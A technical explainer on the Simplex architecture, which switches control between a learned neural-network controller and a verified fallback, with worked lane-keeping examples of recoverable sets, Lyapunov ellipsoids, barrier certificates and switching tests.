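# Simplex switching between a learned controller and a verified fallback, and why frequent switching causes oscillation

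## The Simplex architecture and where it came from

The Simplex architecture is a control software design that lets a machine run under a controller nobody has proved safe. A small switching program transfers control to a second, much simpler controller before the first can do harm. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the idea in the 1990s for upgrading industrial control systems, and researchers now use it to put neural networks in charge of vehicles and robots. If the switching program can also return control to the first controller, the two may alternate many times a second or make the machine swing back and forth more slowly. A good part of the later research deals with this problem.

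In lane keeping, for example, a neural network sets the steering angle of a car on a motorway from its camera image. It drives smoothly and copes with worn markings, but it may have millions of parameters, and no one can show that it will never steer off the road. A short lane-following program runs alongside it, measuring how far the car is from the middle of the lane and steering it back in proportion to that distance. Its steering is stiff, but an engineer can analyse it fully. The network steers most of the time, and the short program takes over when the car is near the edge of the lane.

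The *state* of the car is the list of numbers engineers need to predict its motion, such as its distance from the lane centre, the angle between its heading and the lane, and its speed. A *command* is what a controller sends to the machine, in this case a steering angle. The software reads the state and sends a new command at a fixed interval, the *control period*, perhaps 50 milliseconds. Each command changes the state, the sensors measure the change, and the controller uses that measurement to choose the next command. This loop is called *feedback*. A controller is *stable* about the lane centre if a car that starts a little off centre stays nearby and settles back to the centre. Under an unstable controller, the same small error grows, for instance into a weave that widens with each correction.

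Distance from the centre is not enough by itself. As a made-up but realistic example, suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 25 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide, half a metre off centre. That leaves 0.35 metres between the car and the nearer line. The car is in no danger if it runs parallel to the lane, but if it points two degrees outwards, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second and crosses the line in 0.4 seconds, which leaves eight control periods to correct its course.

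### Three parts and one control cycle

A Simplex system consists of a *learned controller* (high-performance but unverified, here the neural network), a simple *fallback controller*, and *switch logic* that decides in every control period which controller's command reaches the machine. The names vary widely, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), for example, uses "advanced controller", "baseline controller" and "decision module". A switch from the learned controller to the fallback is a *take-over*, and a switch back is a *hand-back*.

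*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives a basic version of the cycle. The tutorial covers runtime assurance in general, the practice of keeping a system safe by checking its commands while it runs and replacing them where needed. The steps below follow its algorithm and add the state estimator that *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) places ahead of both controllers.

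1. The sensors deliver their readings, and the estimator turns them into a state x: offset, heading, speed.
2. The network computes its steering angle u from the latest data, and the fallback computes its own angle v.
3. The switch logic takes a mathematical model F of the car and predicts where the network's command would put it one period later: x′ = F(x, u).
4. The logic checks whether x′ lies in the recoverable set R, the states from which the fallback is sure to keep the car in its lane.
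5. If x′ is in R, the logic sends u to the steering. Otherwise it sends v.
6. The estimator records which command went out, because it needs that for the next estimate, and the cycle starts again.

To see why the car stays safe, suppose it is in R now. If the logic lets u through, it has already checked that the next state is in R. If it sends v, the next state is in R because the engineers chose R so that the fallback never leaves it. Either way, the car begins the next period in R, where the fallback can still keep it safe, and the same reasoning applies again. This holds however the network computes u.

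The logic checks whether the fallback can handle the state that u would lead to, not whether u is good steering. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this approach with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program and has a fast one that is hard to verify. The programmer can use the fast one as long as a checker confirms that its output is in order and a timer catches it if it hangs. If either test fails, the slow program sorts the list. Unlike a sorted list, a steering command may be impossible to check for correctness, so Sha's logic rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest.

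Simplex applies only one controller's command at a time. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) expresses this as a weighted sum of the two commands, with weights that switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 at a take-over. If the network and the fallback output different steering angles at that point, the command jumps from one to the other within a single period.

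### What engineers have to verify

Verifying a component means establishing, by proof or comparably thorough analysis, that it meets its requirements. In a Simplex system, engineers must verify the fallback and the switch logic but not the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the learned controller gets more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A team could retrain the lane-keeping network every week without redoing the safety proof.

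The unverified controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat this system as a case of the same architecture, and it did not need to predict what the pilot might do.

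There is some disagreement about how much of the rest of the system needs proof. One approach places a heavy burden of proof on the fallback. Another, which Hobbs and colleagues also describe, allows an unverified fallback. The fallback proposes an escape path, and the software simulates that path before relying on it. If the fallback later fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed. Both approaches can provide formal guarantees, but the second shifts the burden of proof to the simulation and the checking. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance should add to people's existing confidence in a controller and cannot replace it.

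Verified code is of little use if a fault elsewhere can corrupt it or deny it processor time. Sha therefore asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the architecture software, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault in the stated fault model. The early designs did this with ordinary operating-system tools. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that each module normally has its own memory space, and that the safety controller can have a higher scheduling priority than the application software, so a runaway program cannot delay the safety controller.

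The guarantee also rests on assumptions that a real car can break, such as that the state estimate is right. In Crenshaw's diagram a single model of the world feeds both controllers and the switch logic, so if the camera software mistakes a tar seam for the lane line, all three use the same wrong estimate. Crenshaw had seen a similar problem in a laboratory at the University of Illinois, where model cars sometimes collided until the vision system that located them was rebuilt. The new system reported cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and included its confidence, so that other software could stop a car whose position was in doubt. Designers of the F-16 system faced a worse form of the problem, since a failed navigation unit might have made the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. They made the system stay inactive when a subsystem it depended on had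 failed.

Another assumption is that the model F describes the machine well enough. Hobbs and colleagues write that when the real system departs significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model no longer hold. Unlike a software fault, a burst tyre changes the car's physics, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may stop working correctly after such physical failures, because the fallback and its recoverable set are based on the undamaged machine. The whole cycle must also finish within its period. If a correct take-over comes three periods late, the car drifting at 0.87 metres per second moves another 13 centimetres in that time.

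### Upgrading a plant that cannot stop

The Simplex architecture grew out of a concern about industrial software that people were afraid to change, not out of work on neural networks. Sha and colleagues illustrate the problem with an anecdote. A research department had found a change that improved a factory's yield and had demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The change required only a minor software modification, but the factory never made it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to alter them had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

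They wanted to be able to load a new controller into a running plant and lose nothing if it turned out to be faulty. In their procedure, the system starts the new program alongside the old one, feeds it live data and monitors its output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system turns the old program off and the new one on. They included the waiting step because a controller that comes online without data on the plant's recent history can cause unwanted transients, so they were considering the effects of switching from early on.

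They demonstrated the idea with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing upright on a moving cart. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. They give no figures, so this is better read as a demonstration than as a test.

Engineers usually made such a system dependable through replication, running the same program on several computers and acting on the majority's output. This protects a plant against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy produces the same error at the same time. Replication also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and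 the new program has a bug, the system fails.

Their answer was *analytic redundancy*. Two controllers are analytically redundant if both meet a given set of requirements, even if they produce different outputs from the same input. An airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks are analytically redundant because either keeps the passengers alive, though the cabin is more comfortable. The lane-keeping network and its fallback are also analytically redundant, since both should keep the car between the lines, even though their steering angles may differ in every period.

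When controllers can legitimately disagree, comparing their outputs no longer reveals a fault, so Sha and colleagues judged a controller by its effect on the plant. Two old programs can then no longer outvote a better new one merely because it acts differently. In their three-computer version, one machine leads and the other two monitor whether the plant stays within its requirements. If they can detect a violation, they remove the leader within twice the longest sampling period in the group.

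Over the following years, the group took the idea from software engineering into control theory. In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) examined the control problems the architecture raises and applied it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001) stated the idea in general form in *Using simplicity to control complexity* and considered whether variety among programs makes a system more reliable at all.

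Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* preserve the core of that argument. Complexity causes bugs and budgets are finite, so a team that writes three different versions of a program has a third of the effort for each. In the article's simple model, a program that receives E units of effort works with probability e^(−1/E). With ten units, a single program works with probability 0.90. Three programs with a third of the effort each reach only 0.74, and a majority vote among them reaches 0.83, even on the generous assumption that their faults are independent. On the same formula, the vote is more reliable once E passes about 22, so the slides go too far in concluding that the single program nearly always wins. Sha concludes that a simple, reliable core that can carry out the critical functions matters most, and that variety without such a core may help or hurt. That conclusion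 does not depend on the slides' stronger claim.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its hardware is heavily replicated, with three parallel channels of three different processors each. Sha describes its flight-control software as having two different controllers instead. The normal controller is sophisticated, written specially for the 777 and able to optimise flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller derives from the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. To get the benefits of both, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha counts a program as simple if little about it remains to be checked, so the old control laws qualified because of their long record, regardless of how many lines of code they took.

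### When the untrusted part became a neural network

Foo's slides already list neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that the high-performance side may use, so the architecture allowed them in 2001. The reason for distrusting that side has since changed. A programmer can find the bug in a faulty upgrade and submit a corrected version, but a neural network usually contains no faulty line to correct. It may steer well for hours and then badly for half a second in unusual light, and its builders expect to keep using it without ever verifying it.

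In the traditional design, the fallback "remains in control forever" after a take-over, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. This makes sense for an upgrade, because a program that has nearly toppled the pendulum should go back to its author. It also rules out back-and-forth switching, since control can pass only from the learned controller to the fallback, at most once in a run. For a lane-keeping network the same rule is wasteful, because one bad half-second would leave the passengers with the stiff program for the rest of the journey. Phan and colleagues found relatively little earlier work on handing control back. More recent designs often include it from the start. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which considers controllers trained by trial and error, the switch logic returns control once the system is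 "safe and stable".

Not every early system switched to the simple controller forever. In the pendulum prototype that Crenshaw describes, the decision rule has no memory. The designers drew two envelopes around the upright position, an outer one beyond which the rod falls and a tighter one inside it. The system uses the complex controller's command whenever the pendulum is within the tighter envelope, and the simple controller's command otherwise. The complex controller therefore regains control as soon as the rod is back inside the tighter envelope. The one-step check in the car works the same way, because it chooses afresh every period. A pendulum that hovers at the edge of the tighter envelope can switch controllers and switch back in successive periods.

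## The states from which the fallback can still recover

The pendulum's designers chose a tighter envelope because a rod that has not yet fallen may already be impossible to recover. Similarly, a car well inside its lane may be moving outwards too fast for any steering command to stop it before the edge. Engineers therefore need to work out which states still allow the fallback to keep the car in its lane.

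### The lane calculation

The car in the earlier example touches the line when its centre is 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane. Suppose the engineers set the safety limit at 0.8 metres. Let y be the car's offset from the middle and w its outward speed, and suppose the steering can accelerate the car sideways at up to 2 metres per second squared, without delay.

A body that slows from speed w at a constant rate a travels w²/(2a) before it stops, which here comes to w²/4. A car moving outwards can therefore stay within the limit only if

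y + w²/4 ≤ 0.8.

At an offset of 0.4 metres and an outward speed of 1.0 metre per second, the sum is 0.65, so the fallback can stop the drift 0.65 metres from the middle, inside the limit. At the same offset and 1.3 metres per second, the sum is 0.82, which is over the limit. Even if the fallback steers as hard as it can, the car crosses the limit half a second later at 0.3 metres per second.

The drifting car described earlier starts half a metre off centre and moves outwards at 0.87 metres per second. The sum is 0.69 at the start and passes 0.8 about an eighth of a second later, when the offset reaches 0.61 metres. The fallback must take over within two control periods, even though the car takes eight to reach the line.

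*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) puts no time limit on the fallback's guarantee, because nobody knows in general how long the fallback needs to overcome the machine's momentum.

A set of states can serve as the recoverable set if it lies within the safety limits and the fallback, once it takes over inside the set, always keeps the machine there. Control engineers call a set with the second property *invariant*. The whole lane is within the safety limits but is not invariant, since a fast-drifting car leaves it whatever the fallback does.

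The states that satisfy the lane condition have both properties. While the fallback steers inwards at full effort, y grows at the rate w and w²/4 shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant. When the drift stops, y equals that sum, which is at most 0.8. As the car then moves back towards the middle, a mirror-image condition applies to the opposite line, and the fallback has to start slowing the sideways motion early enough to meet it.

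### An ellipse for a simple fallback

The calculation assumed a fallback that uses all the available steering. A real fallback is usually gentler, and the recoverable set depends on the fallback. For example, a fallback might command a sideways acceleration of −y − 2w, where y is the car's offset from the middle and w is its sideways speed. The −y term pulls the car towards the middle, and the −2w term opposes its sideways motion. Without the −2w term, the car would weave from side to side for ever.

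Under this program, the quantity V = y² + w² changes at the rate 2yw + 2w(−y − 2w) = −4w², which is never positive, so V never rises. V is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that a stable controller drives down over time. If V is at most 0.64 when the fallback takes over, it stays at most 0.64, and the offset never exceeds 0.8. In the region where V is at most 0.64, the program commands no more than 1.79 metres per second squared, which the steering can deliver. This region is a circle of radius 0.8 on a chart of offset against outward speed, and it has both properties a recoverable set needs.

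The table compares the circle with the full-effort condition for four starting states. Its last column gives the largest offset the car reaches if the gentler program takes over in that state.

| Offset y (m) | Outward speed w (m/s) | y + w²/4 (limit 0.80) | y² + w² (limit 0.64) | Largest offset under the gentler program (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
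| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.82 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

In the third row, full-effort steering would barely save the car, and the gentler program would not. In the second row, the gentler program would save the car with 11 centimetres to spare, but the state lies far outside the circle, so switch logic based on the circle would have taken control away from the network earlier than necessary. Engineers call a set that leaves out recoverable states *conservative*. Such a set reduces performance but does not compromise safety, as a set that is too large would.

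The same construction works for a machine with many state variables, provided its motion near the operating point is roughly linear. Wang and colleagues set it out for their fallback. Write the state as a vector x and the fallback's command as Kx, where K is a table of fixed gains. The machine under the fallback then obeys ẋ = Aₘx for some matrix Aₘ. The engineers look for a matrix P that makes V = xᵀPx positive everywhere except at the target state, and for which

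PAₘ + AₘᵀP = −Q,

where xᵀQx is also positive everywhere else. V then falls at the rate xᵀQx, so the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 is invariant.

The ellipsoid must also fit inside the safety limits. If each limit has the form aᵀx ≤ 1, the largest value of aᵀx on the ellipsoid is the square root of aᵀP⁻¹a. The ellipsoid therefore fits if and only if aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1 for every limit, a test that Wang and colleagues credit to a 1999 report by Seto and Sha. Actuator limits have the same form. The fallback's command Kx is linear in the state, so a maximum steering effort u_max adds two more limits, with a = Kᵀ/u_max and a = −Kᵀ/u_max.

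Many ellipsoids pass these tests, and the engineers want the largest. In terms of W = P⁻¹, the tests require that aᵀWa ≤ 1 and that all eigenvalues of AₘW + WAₘᵀ be negative. Both are *linear matrix inequalities*, conditions on the eigenvalues of a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. The matrices that satisfy them form a convex set, so standard software can reliably find the best one without getting stuck at one that is only locally best. The software maximises the determinant of W, which grows with the ellipsoid's volume.

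For the gentler lane program, the largest ellipse is 1.8125y² + yw + w² ≤ 1. It is a quarter larger than the circle and tilted to include cars moving quickly from one side towards the middle. It touches both the offset limit and the steering limit, but it contains slightly less than half of the states from which full-effort steering could save the car.

### Barrier certificates

Ellipsoids suit linear machines that settle at a resting point, but many machines are not linear and never settle. Yang and colleagues study *hybrid systems*, which move continuously but also jump between modes of operation, as a car does between accelerating and braking. In one of their two examples, the fallback repeatedly fills a water tank with a pump, lets it leak, and opens a valve. The water level never settles, so no function can decrease steadily towards a resting level.

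They use *barrier certificates* instead, a method they take from work by Prajna and Jadbabaie in 2004. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state, one for each mode, that meets four conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B never rises while the machine moves under the fallback within a mode.
- A jump between modes never takes B from zero or below to above zero.

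If B starts at zero or below, it can never become positive, so the machine cannot reach an unsafe state. The surface where B equals zero separates the states the method has proved recoverable from the rest. In the lane calculation, B = y + w²/4 − 0.8 is such a function for a car drifting outwards, because it is positive beyond the limit and stays constant under full-effort steering.

To find a certificate, Yang and colleagues write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and require the expressions in the four conditions to be sums of squared polynomials, which can never be negative. Software can then solve the problem in much the same way as the matrix inequalities. The solver works with rounded numbers and sometimes returns a wrong answer, so they check each certificate with the logic solver Z3, which searches for a state that violates any of the conditions.

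The tank is unsafe at level 0 or below and at level 11 or above. In just over a second, the software produced certificates that together cover every level from 0.04 to 10.97, almost the entire safe range. Each certificate covers only one mode, so whether the tank can recover from a given level can depend on the mode in which the fallback starts. At level 10.5, for example, the tank can recover only if the fallback starts with the pump off.

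In the second example, a car has to stop at or before a sign at position 11.3 on its road. The search succeeded only when Yang and colleagues treated the sign as 1.3 units closer than it was. The method therefore counts a car as unrecoverable if it can stop by the sign but not 1.3 units before it.

The method is meant to avoid computing every state the machine could reach under the fallback. The computing time for that tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the safety margins widen as the time horizon grows, so the computation may never produce a usable answer for an unlimited horizon. The paper's own two examples have only one and two continuous variables, and both assume that nothing disturbs the machine. The paper cites a life-support system with ten state variables as evidence that the search itself can handle larger problems.

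### What makes the set smaller

Wet roads and slow steering both shrink the set of states from which a lane-keeping car can recover. On a wet road that halves the available sideways acceleration, the condition becomes y + w²/2 ≤ 0.8. A car at 0.4 metres and 1.0 metre per second, which is safe on a dry road, now has a sum of 0.9, and the fallback can no longer recover it. If the wheels instead take a fifth of a second to respond on a dry road, the same car drifts another 20 centimetres before it begins to slow, and its sum rises from 0.65 to 0.85, which is also over the limit. Switch logic that relies on the original set would leave the network in control in both cases.

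Wang and colleagues address this in RSimplex, their version of the architecture for machines that may suffer physical damage. They represent everything the model leaves out, including damage, as an unknown force on the machine, and assume engineers know its maximum size in advance. Their fallback estimates the force by comparing the machine's motion with the model's prediction, and cancels the part that changes slowly enough to estimate. They prove that the real machine stays within a distance ε of the path an undamaged machine would take under the same fallback.

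The ellipsoid from the undamaged model can be reused if it is shrunk until every point of the smaller ellipsoid is at least ε from the surface of the original. If ε is too large, no such smaller ellipsoid exists. When the fallback takes over inside the smaller ellipsoid, the path predicted by the undamaged model stays inside it, and the real machine, which is never more than ε from that path, stays inside the original. For the lane circle, an ε of 0.1 reduces the radius from 0.8 to 0.7 and the area by almost a quarter.

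Engineers can reduce ε by making the fallback react more strongly or by letting the estimator follow faster changes. However, a stronger reaction can make the ellipsoid long and thin, and shrinking a thin ellipsoid by even a small distance may leave nothing. A faster estimator reduces the fallback's stability margin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting design can be cautious, with a small safe set.

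The RSimplex tests used a simulated linear model of an aircraft's pitching motion. The estimate of the unknown push also serves as a damage alarm, which triggers a take-over when the estimated push exceeds what an undamaged aircraft could produce. In 5,000 runs with an injected physical fault, the alarm detected 99.9 per cent of the faults within 0.2 seconds. It missed a fault that vibrated too quickly for the estimator, and by design it does not react to software errors. In those cases, the ordinary rule triggers a take-over when the aircraft's state drifts to the edge of the shrunken ellipsoid.

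In another run, a software fault made the main controller, here a simple linear one, send random commands from 0.25 seconds onwards. The fallback took over at 0.56 seconds and recovered the aircraft despite two physical faults that followed. The aircraft's state temporarily left the smaller ellipsoid but stayed inside the larger one, consistent with the proof. The guarantee depends on the assumed bound on the damage, and Wang and colleagues exclude broken sensors and actuators altogether. The method would cover a burst tyre only if its effect on the car fell within the bound the engineers had chosen beforehand.

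Several fallbacks can together cover more states than one. Wang and colleagues give each fallback its own ellipsoid and let the learned controller operate anywhere in their union. At a take-over, the logic picks a fallback whose ellipsoid contains the current state. In the lane example, a hard-steering fallback could cover the fast drifts while a gentler one covered the rest. Each ellipsoid guarantees safety only while its own fallback stays in control, so safety under repeated switching needs a separate argument.

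### Recovering by a deadline

The sets described so far guarantee that the machine stays safe under the fallback, and some also guarantee that it eventually settles, but they do not limit how long settling takes. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add a deadline. Given an outer safe region and an inner region in which the main controller works well, they design fallbacks that must bring the machine from the outer region to the inner one within a set time.

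They convert the deadline into a rate at which V must fall. If r is the distance from the target state to the nearest point on the inner region's boundary, R the distance to the farthest point on the outer boundary, and n the number of control periods before the deadline, V must shrink in each period by at least the fraction

1 − (r/R)^(2/n).

Suppose the fallback has to bring the lane-keeping car from the circle of radius 0.8 into one of radius 0.2. With a control period of 50 milliseconds and a deadline of two seconds, V must fall by about 7 per cent each period. A one-second deadline raises that to 13 per cent. Adhikary and Dey write this requirement as another matrix inequality and solve for the fallback's gains and its ellipsoid together.

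In their results, shorter deadlines reduced the number of control periods at which they could find a usable fallback. They tried periods between 20 and 300 milliseconds, because a fallback that runs less often leaves more processor time for other programs. For an aircraft's pitching motion, they found fallbacks at nine periods with a deadline of 2.5 seconds and at five with a deadline of one second. For an inverted pendulum, which was harder to control, they found fallbacks at eight periods with a deadline of 2.5 seconds and at three with a deadline of two seconds. With a deadline of one second, the pendulum's ellipsoids were too small to use.

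Adhikary and Dey present the deadline as guaranteed, but their proof has a gap because it drops a constant factor M from its bound on the machine's distance from the target. Dropping M is valid only if the ellipsoid is a sphere. In a long, thin ellipsoid, the machine can still be outside the inner region at the deadline even if V falls on schedule. The evidence for the deadlines therefore comes from their simulations, which used linear models of both machines. Every recovery they plot met its deadline.

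### Choosing the set to suit the road

A single recoverable set must be valid in every condition the machine may meet, including many that do not apply at the moment. In a left-hand bend, a car that has drifted to the right must turn further to get back than a car that has drifted to the left. A single set for left-hand bends, right-hand bends and straight roads contains only states that are recoverable in all three.

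Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compute a separate set for each range of path curvature. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within one metre of its path. They find an ellipsoid around the path in which the fallback is stable at every curvature. Then they divide the remaining states into boxes and, for each box, compute bounds on every trajectory the robot could follow from it under the fallback. A box belongs to the recoverable set if all these trajectories stay within the one-metre limit and enter the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds. If a box fails, the software splits it and tests the pieces. The resulting set can have any shape, so it can include some recoverable states that an ellipse would leave out. The computation takes about 100 minutes for each fallback, but engineers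 run it only once, before the robot drives.

While the robot drives, the software estimates which curvatures lie ahead during the time a recovery could take, and keeps only the states that are recoverable at all of them. This set is at least as large as the set of states recoverable at every possible curvature. The robot also has two fallbacks, one driving at 1.0 metre per second and the other at 1.5, and the learned controller may continue as long as either fallback could recover from the next state.

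Jäger and colleagues first tested this in simulation, using the same equations they had used to compute the sets. They ran each arrangement 1,000 times and reversed the main controller's turning command for three seconds in every run. The slow fallback alone took over at an average offset of 0.41 metres, and the fast one alone at 0.39 metres. When both were available, the average was 0.44 metres, so the main controller kept control slightly longer. The robot never went more than 0.98 metres from its path.

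The real robot did much worse with the same sets because the equations don't include wheel slip or the motors' response time. Jäger and colleagues compensated by making the switch logic predict the robot's state further ahead, so the fallback took over sooner. The table totals their results on circular paths over three curvatures and three fallbacks.

| Prediction ahead | Take-overs | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest offset (m) |
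|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

All three violations at half a second occurred with both fallbacks available, the arrangement that had let the main controller go furthest in simulation. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to the logic switching straight to the faster fallback during a recovery. They conclude that the architecture maintains safety, but on the real robot the longest prediction was the only one that kept every arrangement safe. They chose 0.6 seconds for a final trial on an urban course, with a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in all three runs, though the fallback was needed only about once per run.

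The longer prediction compensates for an error in the sets but doesn't correct it, and Jäger and colleagues found the right length by testing on this robot. They propose including wheel slip and motor delay in the equations they use to compute the sets, so that the margin would come from the proof.

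## How the switch decides that the fallback must take over

The switch logic must check the network's latest command against the recoverable set in every control period, before the command reaches the steering. The basic test uses the one-step prediction from the control cycle described earlier. If the command would take the car out of the set, the switch brings in the fallback while the car is still inside.

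### Looking one period ahead

Take a car that is 0.4 metres from the middle of the lane and drifting outwards at 1.2 metres per second, with a fallback that can use the full 2 metres per second squared of steering. Its sum y + w²/4 is 0.76, just under the limit of 0.8. The network now commands an outward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. After a control period of 0.05 seconds, the offset and speed would be

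y′ = 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.05 + ½ × 2 × 0.05² = 0.4625

w′ = 1.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.3

and the sum would be 0.4625 + 1.3²/4 = 0.885. The logic rejects the command, and the fallback stops the drift 0.76 metres from the middle.

A test of the current state alone would have accepted the command, because 0.76 is below the limit. One period later, even full steering could stop the car only at 0.885 metres, beyond the 0.85 metres at which it touches the line.

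The outcome depends on the command as well as the state. If the network commands no sideways acceleration, the predicted sum is 0.82 and the fallback still takes over. If the network is steering inwards at 1 metre per second squared, the sum is 0.789 and the network keeps control. In this state, the network has to steer inwards at about 0.65 metres per second squared or more to keep control.

The earlier safety argument for a single period extends to the whole drive by induction. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the states at the start of successive periods, and suppose x₀ is in the recoverable set R. If xₖ is in R, then xₖ₊₁ is too, whichever command the logic sends, so every state is in R. The proof depends on an accurate model, a recoverable starting state and an invariant set.

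This sequence covers only the instants at which the software reads the sensors. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a take-over if the command could make the machine unsafe at any time during the next period, or if it could leave the machine unrecoverable at the end of it. The first condition hardly matters for the lane-keeping car, because a car that starts and ends a 50-millisecond period within the limit can stray past it by at most 0.6 millimetres. It matters more for a machine with a longer control period.

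Because of measurement errors, the logic has to predict a range of states instead of a single one, and it may accept the command only if every state in that range is recoverable. Suppose the network steers back at 1 metre per second squared and the measured outward speed is 1.2 metres per second, but the true speed could be 1.25. The sum could then reach 0.821 instead of 0.789, so the fallback has to take over.

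Taking over too often does not invalidate the safety proof, because the fallback can keep the car in R from any state in R. But if the switch never let the network drive, the network would be useless. The switch therefore needs a test that avoids unnecessary take-overs and finishes in time, and no single test does this best for every machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the switching rule as something engineers have to design for each use case.

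### Fixed envelopes and short forecasts

The test that needs the least computation checks whether the state lies inside a region computed in advance, such as the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. This takes only a few multiplications, so even a small processor can do it. Some designs test only the current state, not the command, which keeps the switch logic simple. To stay safe, they have to shrink the region by the furthest that any command could move the machine in one period.

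In the lane example, the worst command adds 0.1w + 0.005 to the sum of a car drifting outwards at speed w. A test that ignores the command therefore requires y + w²/4 + 0.1w + 0.005 ≤ 0.8. The car at 0.4 metres and 1.2 metres per second fails this test even if the network is steering back as hard as it can.

The ellipsoid also excludes some recoverable states. In the earlier example, the gentler lane program could recover a car at 0.4 metres and 1.0 metre per second, even though that state is outside its circle. Switch logic can identify such a state by simulating the program from there. With the steering limited to 2 metres per second squared, the car enters the circle after 0.23 seconds, at an offset of 0.58 metres, and the proof for the circle applies from then on. The logic can therefore accept a command that leads to this state, but it has to forecast about five periods of motion to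 do so.

*Real-time reachability* makes this kind of forecast for a range of states at once. The software divides the forecast into short time steps and, for each step, computes a box that contains every state the machine could then be in. The boxes also contain some states that the machine cannot reach, so the test may raise a false alarm. If the model and its error bounds are right, the test detects every real danger within the forecast. If time remains in the control period, the software halves the time step and computes a tighter set of boxes. It can stop after any completed round and still have a valid result.

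In 2014, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combined such a computation with analysis done in advance, and proved that the combination keeps the system safe. In a test on an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, the learned controller could operate in a region 227 per cent larger than with the earlier approach, or more than three times the size. The longer journal version, published in 2016 under the same title, describes the region as "over twice as large", so 227 per cent may be the ratio of the two sizes and not the increase. It also reports running the computation on ARM processors and on AVR microcontrollers, which are small, cheap chips. Until then, engineers had mostly done such computations on ordinary computers before the machine ran.

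### A test derived from a barrier certificate

Damare and colleagues avoid boxes by predicting a single number, the value of a barrier certificate. They write it as h and reverse the sign used earlier in this account, so that h is positive where the fallback can keep the machine safe and negative at unsafe states. Their switch logic estimates h at the end of the next control period from its present value and its rates of change:

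ĥ = h + ηḣ + η²ḧ/2 + …

Here η is the length of the period, ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the proposed command, and ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes. The estimate ĥ is a Taylor expansion cut off after a few terms, so it has some error. Damare and colleagues compute an upper bound λ on that error in advance, and the fallback takes over if ĥ − λ is zero or less.

For the car drifting outwards, h = 0.8 − y − w²/4, and an outward acceleration a gives ḣ = −w(1 + a/2). At y = 0.4 metres and w = 1.2 metres per second, h is 0.04. The command of 2 metres per second squared makes ḣ equal to −2.4, so after one period h is estimated as 0.04 − 0.05 × 2.4 = −0.08. Subtracting the error bound of 0.005 gives −0.085. This is the same overshoot as before, 0.8 − 0.885, but this method doesn't require computing the next state.

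The error bound holds only while the machine stays within a stated range of operation, so Damare and colleagues shrink that range by the most each variable could change in one period. The fallback also takes over if the current state is outside the smaller range. This can be quite conservative. If the lane program's range allowed offsets up to 0.8 metres and sideways speeds up to 1.8 metres per second, the car could move 9 centimetres sideways in one period at the highest speed. The fallback would then take over at every offset beyond 0.71 metres, even if the car was running parallel to the lane.

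The proof that this test meets the two requirements has a small gap. It treats the predicted value at the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, which is wrong if h dips and recovers in between. Checking the lowest predicted value during the period would close the gap.

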